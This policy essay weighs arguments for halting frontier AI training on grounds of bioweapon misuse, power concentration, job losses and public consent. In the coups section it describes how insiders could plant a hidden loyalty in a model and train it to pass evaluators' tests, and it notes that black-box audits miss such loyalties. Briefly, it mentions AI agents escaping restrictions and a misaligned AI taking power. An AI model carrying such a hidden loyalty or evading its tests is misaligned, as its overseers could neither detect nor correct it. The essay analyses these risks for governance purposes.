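The main safeguard is a filter, a second AI that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model: Fable, which is sold to the public with strong filters on biology, and Mythos, which has looser filters and is sold only to organizations Anthropic has vetted.

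Filtering biology is difficult because the same knowledge can be used to cure people or to kill them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from the toxic parts of a snake's venom. Someone planning harm can present the work as ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to stop them will also stop many honest scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's filters obstructed researchers often enough that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026, though it still bars work such as virology and toxicology.

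Filters also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the conversations took place from May 2025 to April 2026. The company failed to notice for eleven months. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger, but a safeguard that can be off that long unnoticed is not a strong reason for confidence. Even with safeguards in place, about 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models.

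Anthropic (2026) reports biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, in one case someone wanted help making a virus more harmful. Except for one case of illicit copying, all the misuse Anthropic reported involved its less capable model families, not Fable or Mythos.

### Viruses designed by AI

AI models trained on genetic sequences raise concerns, as chatbots do. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute used one to write complete genomes for viruses. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the model's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) still treats AI-made viruses as a reason to build defenses before anyone demonstrates a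 weapon.

Specialized models like this used to be hard for outsiders to operate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose AI agents that can increasingly run them without much help. This lets more people use the specialized models and lets experts test many more designs. A working design on a screen is still some way from a weapon. But any assessment of this threat has to consider the general and specialized models together, and a halt might cover only one of them.

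### What a halt would add

A halt on training would keep the danger near its present level rather than remove it. If Anthropic is right, models that can help with known weapons already exist, and they would keep running. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is explicitly meant to preserve access to current AI. Stolen or published copies of models would also remain in circulation. People could also make existing models more useful by connecting them to laboratory equipment or specialized tools.

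A training cap might also miss specialized models, because many of them need far less computation than a frontier system. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes how a drug-discovery AI, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That AI was not a frontier model. A training halt could, however, prevent the development of general models that can replace rare experts or make existing tools easy enough for almost anyone to use.

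In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 skilled forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent when respondents learned the result of the Active Site trial. They said it would be 0.7 percent if a later trial found that 25 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without it.

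Suppose a halt prevented that entire rise, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. It would save an average of 400 lives a year if the outbreak killed 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it killed 10 million. The first number is far too small to justify stopping a technology that might speed up medicine, but the second might be enough. The case therefore depends on very large outbreaks, about which nobody has good data, and the forecasters were not asked about them separately. Their answers also include laboratory accidents. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but 5 percent did, so they may tend to overestimate AI.

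The arguments above compare a halt with doing nothing, but a halt also has to be better than milder measures. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. These checks obstruct attackers whichever AI they used, including AI that is already available. They work less well if some suppliers don't check or if AI helps people evade them, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on tests of evading them. Developers of specialized models can also leave dangerous data out of training, as the Arc Institute's did. Most scientists lose little from this, but someone with the data could restore the missing ability by training the model further.

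Public-health defenses such as early detection, good protective equipment and fast vaccine production would limit an attack that everything else had failed to stop. They would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth funding even if the fear of AI turns out to be exaggerated. Guerra's article suggests that a fast response might also deter attackers, by making an attack less likely to achieve anything. This would probably do little to deter someone who just wanted to kill.

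No single measure is enough, but several imperfect ones can be strong together. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of attempts, fewer than 1 percent get through. But the layers may not be independent, because an AI that can help an attacker disguise a DNA order may also be able to help them get past the remaining layers. One capable model would then weaken every layer at once. This is the best argument for a halt on grounds of misuse, because limiting the attacker's AI protects all the other defenses. Its strength depends on whether future models will weaken the layers faster than defenders, who can also use AI, strengthen them.

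How much a halt would help also depends on who is attacking. According to a policy analysis summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), defenders can block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state. An American company's filters can't restrict a government that trains its own model. An international halt could deny that government a more capable model if the government complied, but it would already have scientists and laboratories.

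On its own, misuse makes a better case for strict safeguards and rapid spending on defense than for stopping all frontier training now. It makes a reasonable case for a conditional halt that takes effect if a model approaches CB-2 while defenses are still weak. The condition for ending such a halt would be unusually clear. Governments could lift it once suppliers everywhere screened DNA orders and vaccine makers could respond to an unknown virus in weeks, neither of which requires solving alignment. They would have to weigh the delay against the medicine it postponed, since the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon", according to a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026).

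A conditional halt is difficult in practice because the evidence arrives late. The Active Site trial tested the models of mid-2025, but its results came out in February 2026, and the explanation for much of the failure followed in November. By then, better models had replaced the ones it tested. The GovAI article advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them. Governments that wanted the option of a halt would also have to prepare in advance, and to choose a trigger they could measure before release.

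Cyberattacks, the other misuse that people often cite, make a weaker case for a halt than biological weapons do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But finding a flaw is also the first step in fixing it, and a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, which nobody can do with a vaccine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which the company gives selected defenders and infrastructure providers its strongest cybersecurity model while keeping stricter safeguards on the public version. Defenders with that head start may gain at least as much as attackers, though hospitals and small firms that are slow to install repairs could still end up worse off. A halt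 would deny better tools to both sides, and attackers could still use the ones they already have.

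## Concentration of power as a reason to halt

Safety filters limit what the public can do with an AI, but they don't constrain the people who control the filters. Executives can switch them off for themselves, and a government may be able to demand an unfiltered version for its own officials. These people also already have far more money, staff and legal authority than any terrorist.

AI could concentrate power in three ways. An executive or an official might use it to seize control of a state. A government already in power might use it to repress its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it. Or a few companies might become so rich and so necessary that they permanently dominated the economy and politics, without breaking a law. One of these can lead to another, but a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others. For example, breaking up a dominant AI company would not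 stop a dictator from buying AI from the smaller companies that replaced it.

### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and it fails if enough of them hesitate. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, cites work that treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which each unit looks for signs of who is winning before deciding whether to obey.

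Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal used to stop coups. They also worry about AI with secret loyalties, which would serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best models, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers who would never leak the plan. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) presents a scenario with an executive and a few trusted researchers in this position.

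In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained how someone might plant a secret loyalty in an AI model. The staff who run the last stage of training, which shapes a model's personality and goals, could add a step and leave it out of the records. Another team would normally test the finished model, but if the plotters could read that team's code, they could train the model to pass the tests. The model might then instill the same loyalty in the next generation of AI, and eventually in the systems it helped design for the army.

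That last step may be the hardest. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialized systems rather than one general model that runs every drone and robot. The disloyal model would have to build them all so that a small group could control them, without alerting military reviewers who are already looking for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible.

He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and calls the number "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a plotter would have to be willing to do something outrageous and that the plan would then have to work. He gave each about a 40 percent chance, for a combined 16 percent. He added that a coup could come from a company or from the head of government, so perhaps he should add the two chances. These numbers are guesses, but even a fraction of 10 percent would be alarming for a harm this grave.

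A small group can take power without military force. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that small groups have historically taken power through military coups, armed uprisings and the removal of checks and balances, and that AI could help with any of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders extending their own powers than through classic coups. A president who replaced officials with obedient AI over several years might never do anything that looked like a coup.

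### What the argument assumes about AI

This reason to halt doesn't depend on AI disobeying anyone. Plotters couldn't rely on a model with goals of its own, and Davidson told AXRP that company leaders who feared misalignment might hesitate to put their AI into the army. Better alignment could therefore make a coup easier, if it means obedience to whoever is in charge. According to a comment under *AI-enabled coups*, misalignment could still make the outcome worse, because plotters couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI while it seized power for them, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself.

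It is harder to do without rapid progress. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B on the same growth path. If output doubles every year, A will always produce about 1.4 times as much as B. But growth might itself speed up, as Forethought considers possible, and then a small lead becomes proportionally larger. A simple curve of this kind makes output proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time now and *T* is the date at which the curve shoots up to infinity. A's lead is then

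A's output ÷ B's output = (*T*_B − *t*) ÷ (*T*_A − *t*).

If A's date is 5 years away and B's is 5.5, A produces 10 percent more than B today, twice as much after 4.5 years and six times as much after 4.9. Output can't really grow to infinity, but A only needs to keep its lead long enough to use it. Forethought suggests that A could buy up rare materials or the best sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value.

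To stage a coup, a company would probably need a large lead over its competitors in AI, or a great deal of secrecy. If competitors sold models nearly as good, the army and the courts could use them to defend themselves. So people who reject sudden takeover because they doubt that AI will improve fast should also doubt this scenario.

A head of government doesn't need a lead in AI, because they already command the army and the police and could replace the people in them with AI over ten years as easily as over one. Permanent repression is therefore the concern about concentrated power that depends least on rapid progress. AI would free rulers from the fear of their own security forces, though *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* observes that it would also make them dependent on whoever supplies the AI. A dictatorship wouldn't necessarily become poor and weak, either. Davidson suggests that a dictator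 could let markets run the economy and put loyal AI in charge of the important decisions, although he says he hasn't thought much about whether this would work.

To become dominant, a company needs a lasting lead, but it does not have to gain that lead quickly. Control of chips, data and customers might be enough. Corporate dominance is the least serious of the three, since a country whose elections and courts still work can tax, regulate or break up a company.

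### How concentrated frontier AI already is

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. That leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. These national shares don't measure how much any one company controls. Several American companies compete at the frontier, so none has a monopoly.

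Access to the strongest models became less equal in 2026, partly for safety reasons. Anthropic reserved Mythos for vetted organizations. This is sensible protection against biological weapons, but it also gives a small group the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

Power over AI policy may be concentrated too. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, warned that roughly 15 people were improvising AI governance and that moving oversight into intelligence agencies could let the government restrict who gets frontier models. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the matter. Richmond also reports that the Department of War was winding down its contracts with Anthropic to zero by the end of the year. A military with several suppliers can drop one of them, which limits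 each company's power over the state but also means that one company's refusal won't stop a government.

Ball opposes a ban on superintelligence, but he told Wiblin that he would worry about "power imbalances" if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion. That is more than the United States economy produces in a year.

### Whether a halt would concentrate power too

In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argues that a ban would create the monopoly that people fear. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by theorizing, he says, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that work, and the result would be a monopoly or perhaps "a global governmental cartel".

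Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that governments could regulate AI as they regulate medicines, letting any company build a powerful system if it showed independent experts that the harms were acceptably small. This licensing scheme avoids a monopoly, but it amounts to a halt only while nobody can meet the standard. During that time, somebody still has to decide who may do the dangerous research.

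Licensing can also protect incumbents. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, argues that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service, so rules that keep full models inside a few approved companies entrench those companies. Ball, by contrast, expects industries that feel threatened by AI to use the regulator against it. Both could happen, since everyone with something to protect has reason to try to influence a powerful regulator.

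The remaining objection is that whoever ran the system for enforcing a halt would control one of the world's most important resources. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Officials would also track the researchers able to advance AI, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate. An executive council would govern the system, with the United States and China as its first members.

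Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present path is much worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system is aligned, the handful of people who control it might gain unrivalled economic and military power that nobody could ever take back. A halt prevents this and gives governments time to create better institutions. The draft also suggests keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control between countries and requiring transparency. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies.

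This is a good answer to someone who wants governments to do nothing, but a weaker one to someone who wants several companies operating under strict regulation, because the draft's reply on authoritarianism doesn't compare a halt with that option. The draft's suggestions for ending the halt also include a single, globally monitored AI project, which could become the monopoly Ball predicts unless many countries shared control of it.

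How intrusive a halt would be depends on how well it limits algorithm research as well as chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends chip tracking against the charge that it would create a "global panopticon", and counting chips in data centers is indeed very different from reading people's messages. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual machines, so the privacy of ordinary computer owners depends on how well the draft's ban on algorithm research works.

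The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has designed a slowdown with the concentration of power in mind. Its 2026 proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified deal between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan would let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities and require them to publish their training methods. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown.

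Plan A answers Ball's objection better than the MIRI draft does, because no single group can work alone. But *AI 2040*, a critical post on LessWrong, says the deal has no decision procedures. That is a serious gap in a plan meant to spread power, since somebody has to settle disputes and decide when development may speed up. In the comments, a defender answered a related worry about surveillance by arguing that most of the alternative plans would be worse, because they would leave fewer frontier companies and a public that knew less about how those companies trained their AI.

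### Spreading power without a halt

Davidson's remedies don't include a halt. He told the AXRP podcast that the best arrangement is probably several competing AI companies under careful regulation. He thinks a single government project could be safer than the status quo if its designers planned carefully for the risk of concentrated power, but he expects it to be worse than several regulated companies. He also thinks companies should train AI to obey the law instead of any one person, and that no individual should command all of an army's AI.

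With two separate developers, each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties. One AI could control a military robot while the other had the power to shut it down. Companies could also store copies of their models securely, so that investigators could test them years later with better methods. Plotters would then have to consider the risk that later tests would expose them.

Audits are a weak defense against a model's secret loyalties if the auditors can only question the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such audits rarely detected a secret loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom the model served, but that checks of the training data detected it reliably. Auditors therefore need access to the company's training process, and companies may resist giving it.

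Separation of powers can fail if the checks on a leader all depend on the same AI company. Suppose a president turns an AI-run army against the legislature. A court can order the systems shut down, the legislature can cut off their computing, and loyal commanders can switch to a backup. If all three remedies depend on one company, the president needs only that company's help to block them, whereas if each depends on a different company, the president needs the help of all three. Dividing power helps only if, as *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* puts it, "no single coalition can neutralize every recovery path". Governments can check for such shared dependence before they automate anything.

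Antitrust law could help keep several suppliers in business, but it is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not win a ruling that Google had broken the law until August 2024. That pace might be tolerable if one company's lead grew slowly, but it would be far too slow if the lead doubled in months. Antitrust law also does little to limit the power of a government that can buy from every company.

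Wider access to models would help courts, journalists and opposition parties keep up with the people they are supposed to watch. Publishing a model's parameters gives the widest access, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a weapon, and nobody can recall the copies. Governments could instead guarantee that legislatures and courts get the same models as the executive, which seems to achieve much of the benefit at far less risk.

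Even AI that always obeys the law has a drawback. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because its founders broke British law. An army of law-abiding machines would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that a simple version of his proposal might lock in too much, and that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

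For a democracy, these measures together look better than a halt on training, as long as no company is close to a decisive lead. It is easier to justify a narrower halt that bans AI soldiers and AI police until the government can show that no single official or company could turn them against the public. This ban would constrain a president as well as a company executive, and would not affect medicine or most other uses of AI. A halt on training becomes more reasonable if one company starts to pull far ahead, because courts and legislatures might not be able to react in time.

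Autocracies are a harder problem. Davidson thinks there is a very large risk that the leaders of China and Russia will use AI to make their power permanent, and he says he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing it. Audits and separation of powers need independent institutions, which these countries mostly lack. Davidson thinks refusing to sell AI to autocracies would only delay the problem, since China will eventually build its own and could sell it to others. A worldwide cap on training would at least keep these rulers from getting better AI. But they would have to agree to the cap, and they could still automate their police with the AI they already have.

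## Job losses as a reason to halt

AI can also hurt people when nobody is abusing their power. A company that replaces its clerks with software breaks no law and may charge its customers less, but the clerks lose their jobs. Senator Sanders wants to slow AI down partly to protect workers like them.

Proponents of a halt fear that AI will destroy jobs faster than workers can retrain and governments can expand their welfare systems. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), commissioned by Sanders, warns that retraining may not work this time, because a factory worker can't escape by learning to code if AI takes the coding jobs too. Workers would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, perhaps permanently. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports that Sanders wants to give Congress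 time to debate guardrails. His data center bill would keep its freeze in place until Congress passed laws to prevent job displacement and share the wealth.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed group of American firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

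Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, not from job losses in the exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks instead of helping with them.

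Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against a popular alternative explanation, that higher rates caused it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar trouble in a monthly government survey. They compared unemployment among 22-to-25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026 with that in previous summers, among older graduates, and among young people without a degree. Unemployment among the young graduates had not risen significantly, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer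 and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed.

In *Generative AI*, a study from France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that companies using AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. An older analysis by Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab found that America's mix of occupations had remained broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

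Attempts to count the people who have lost a job to AI are less reliable. *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit*, a statement by the American electrical workers' union UE, reports that employers attributed 21,490 layoffs to AI in April 2026, more than to any other cause. But American employers lay off well over a million people in a normal month, and some may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from that summer. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them advance. Neither the layoff count nor the survey includes jobs that employers never advertised, which is where the payroll data suggest most of the effect has been.

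Losing a job can do lasting harm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are harmed most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer.

### What people predict

AI executives have predicted far greater job losses than economists have measured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft as expecting AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Both men work for companies that sell AI, so they have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. Fairlie and Wu note that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says AI has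 displaced fewer workers so far than he thought it would.

Tests of AI's abilities are better evidence than executives' opinions. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Most jobs are less clearly defined than a freelance project, which comes with instructions and ends in a product that can be judged, so an AI that can do 41 percent of the projects can't necessarily do 41 percent of jobs. But the score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, so it would be rash to assume that payroll data will keep showing so little disruption.

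The most widely repeated forecast is that the United States could lose nearly 100 million jobs within a decade. It comes from the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, who took 15,638 tasks from a government database covering 774 occupations. They asked a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whether AI and machines could automate each task within ten years fully, partly, with a human involved, or not at all. The staff averaged the answers for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and turned the result into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in each occupation and added up the results to get 97 million, or roughly six in ten American jobs.

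The weakest step is turning a share of tasks into a share of workers. If AI takes over 60 percent of the work in an occupation, this method removes 60 workers out of every 100. But automation usually makes a service cheaper, and people may then buy more of it. The number of workers still needed is

workers needed = workers now × (1 − share of work automated) × (new demand ÷ old demand).

If demand grows by half, the occupation needs 100 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 60 workers, so 40 lose their jobs. If demand grows to two and a half times its old level, nobody loses their job. The method also leaves out new occupations, and it assumes that employers will pay for AI to do whatever GPT-4.1 labels as possible for AI.

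The staff acknowledge much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling the result one potential future. The result is a rough guess at how much work machines might be able to do by 2035, and a poor estimate of how many people will be out of work.

### What the argument needs

For job losses to justify a halt, the displacement first has to be large and fast compared with the rate at which people find new work. A simple formula shows how the two interact:

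extra unemployed people = workers displaced per year × average years to find another job.

Taken at face value, the staff's number means that 9.7 million people lose their jobs each year. If they need six months on average to find new work, about 4.9 million more people are unemployed at any time, or roughly 3 percent of the American labor force. If they need two years, the number is 19.4 million, or about 11 percent. The first would be a bad recession, and the second would be worse than anything since the 1930s. A halt reduces the number of workers displaced, while retraining and job-search help reduce the time they spend unemployed.

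A pause would help workers only if governments used the time to prepare and the job losses were spread out. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies might introduce several years of progress in the year after it ends, and workers would face more job losses at once than without a pause.

As with gradual disempowerment, a cap on training helps only if the harm comes from AI that developers haven't built yet. This may be the hardest premise to defend in the case of job losses. Suppose today's models could do 40 percent of office work but companies have handed over only 10 percent. Under a cap on training, companies would still hand over the other 30 percent as managers learned to use the models they already had. The slowdown in hiring young people has also happened with models that a cap would leave in use.

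A freeze on data centers addresses the worry about jobs somewhat better, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. With fewer chips, AI labor would cost more and employers would replace people more slowly. But the freeze would also make AI more expensive for workers who use it to do their jobs better, and in the payroll study, employment in such jobs was flat or rising.

### Sharing the gains instead

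The standard economic objection to a halt is that it would forgo money that could compensate workers who lose their jobs. The Senate staff cite Goldman Sachs as predicting that AI could eliminate 300 million jobs worldwide, but the headline of the article they cite was that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent. If the American economy of about $30 trillion grew by the same percentage, it would produce an extra $2.1 trillion a year, or $210,000 for each of 10 million displaced workers. Delaying the full gain by five years would cost about $10 trillion, and some of the people who missed out would be poorer than the workers the halt protected.

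Growth and job losses also tend to go together. If AI can replace tens of millions of people, it is probably producing a great deal, so a halt would sacrifice the most output when displacement is worst. The exception is what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. A machine, such as an automated phone system, can be just cheap enough to replace a worker while adding hardly anything to output. Halting that kind of AI would sacrifice little, but it is seldom at the frontier.

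Supporters of a halt can reply that the gains might never reach workers. According to Senate staff, American productivity has risen by 150 percent since 1973, while average real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. The wage figure leaves out benefits such as health insurance, so it overstates the problem, but few people would claim that workers got their full share of the gains.

The staff proposed sharing the benefits of automation through a tax on robots, a requirement that large corporations give workers at least 20 percent of their stock, and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. They didn't ask for a halt. Stock in your employer is little use if your employer no longer needs you, so a public fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid everyone a dividend would protect the unemployed better. A 32-hour week would spread the same hours over 25 percent more workers, but paying the old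 weekly wage would make each hour 25 percent more expensive and give employers another reason to automate. A robot tax would weaken that incentive, but it would discourage useful machines along with so-so ones.

Money can't replace everything that a job provides. Researchers have long found that unemployed people become unhappier than their lost income would explain. Part of that unhappiness may come from the shame of being out of work when others aren't, and retired people often cope well. A society with little work for anyone might therefore be less miserable than the evidence on unemployment implies. It is harder to compensate people for losing bargaining power and the political influence that goes with it, because politicians would set any dividend that replaced their wages.

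Limits on particular uses of AI protect jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. A law requiring a human driver in every heavy truck would help truck drivers immediately, even if frontier development continued, and wouldn't restrict medical research. It would also keep freight more expensive than it needs to be, and a country couldn't protect every occupation this way without giving up most of the gains from automation.

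A Congress willing to stop the whole AI industry should find it easier to tax the industry, so it is hard to see why workers would need the halt first. The best answer is that AI companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, but under a freeze they would lobby for a law to share the wealth, because only that law would let them build again. This might work, but it supports a freeze as a bargaining tactic and does little to show whether stopping frontier AI is good in itself.

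Based on the evidence from 2026, taxes, broad ownership and a few limits on use are a better response to job losses than halting training. A halt would become more defensible if layoffs began to exceed hiring across the economy and new models were clearly the cause.

### Where unions stand

Most American unions want to regulate AI at work without pausing its development. *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution from the June convention of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, demands bargaining over AI, a stronger safety net and a share of the gains. It says workers should help decide "how and whether" companies develop AI, but its section on AI doesn't ask for a pause. When Semafor reporter Mueller suggested to Liz Shuler, the federation's president, that she would not support a data center moratorium, Shuler replied, "No." She was also skeptical of giving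 the government shares in AI companies.

Unions disagree about halting data center construction, partly because it employs union members. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers told its members to lobby against a moratorium, while National Nurses United endorsed one. The AAUP, which represents university professors, also backs the moratorium. The president of the flight attendants' union wanted a slowdown, though as of June her union hadn't formally endorsed the bill. The president of an office workers' union has argued that labor should oppose data centers because of the technology they make possible.

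In the spring, Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, declined to back the data center moratorium. But on December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks. She mentions workers' economic security, but her main reason is that AI is outpacing people's ability to control it. Sanders likewise opened his September call for a pause, *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), with AI agents that had escaped their restrictions. Australia's union federation has made a milder request. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, its secretary, Donnelly (2026), asks the government to license AI models and ban those that cause harm by operating unsafely.

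## Public consent as a reason to halt

Some people would object to a handful of companies transforming everyone's life without asking, even if superintelligence turned out to be safe, criminals couldn't misuse it and every displaced worker received generous compensation. In their view, the companies would have had no right to make that decision. A surgeon who operates on someone against their will has wronged the patient even if the operation succeeds.

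### Consent to a risk and consent to a change

People who live below a planned dam may worry that it will burst, and engineers can answer them by showing that it is sound. But villagers upstream may object that the reservoir will flood their homes, and better engineering doesn't help them because this will happen even if the dam works perfectly.

Even a perfectly safe superintelligence would probably do much of the work and make many of the decisions that people now regard as theirs. Parents may not want that world for their children. Most arguments about AI concern the risk that something goes wrong, but this objection would still apply if a system passed every safety test.

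The argument for a halt is that superintelligence needs the public's approval, because it would change life for everyone, including people who never use it, and nobody could opt out. The companies building it answer to shareholders and customers, who can't approve it on everyone else's behalf. On this view, the companies should wait because the public hasn't approved it.

The last step is the hardest to defend because it treats silence as refusal. Silence usually counts as permission, and companies don't need a public vote to launch a new phone. Supporters can answer that waiting leaves society free to agree later, while going ahead may be impossible to undo. The argument therefore depends on the change being nearly irreversible. Supporters also have to account for people who lose by waiting, such as patients whose diseases superintelligence might have cured, since they didn't consent to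 the delay either.

People's use of AI tools is poor evidence that they approve of building superintelligence. Someone may use a chatbot only to draft emails, and people who don't use one would have to live with superintelligence too. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, 46 percent used AI tools at least weekly, while 44 percent had used them minimally or not at all.

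### The Statement on Superintelligence

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the best-known demand for consent, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement* calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

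The prohibition stays in place until both conditions are met, so even if researchers proved that superintelligence would be safe, development would remain illegal until the public accepted it. The second condition rests on the premises that a transformation this large requires public approval and that developers must wait until they have it. Neither premise depends on a claim about takeover, fast or slow.

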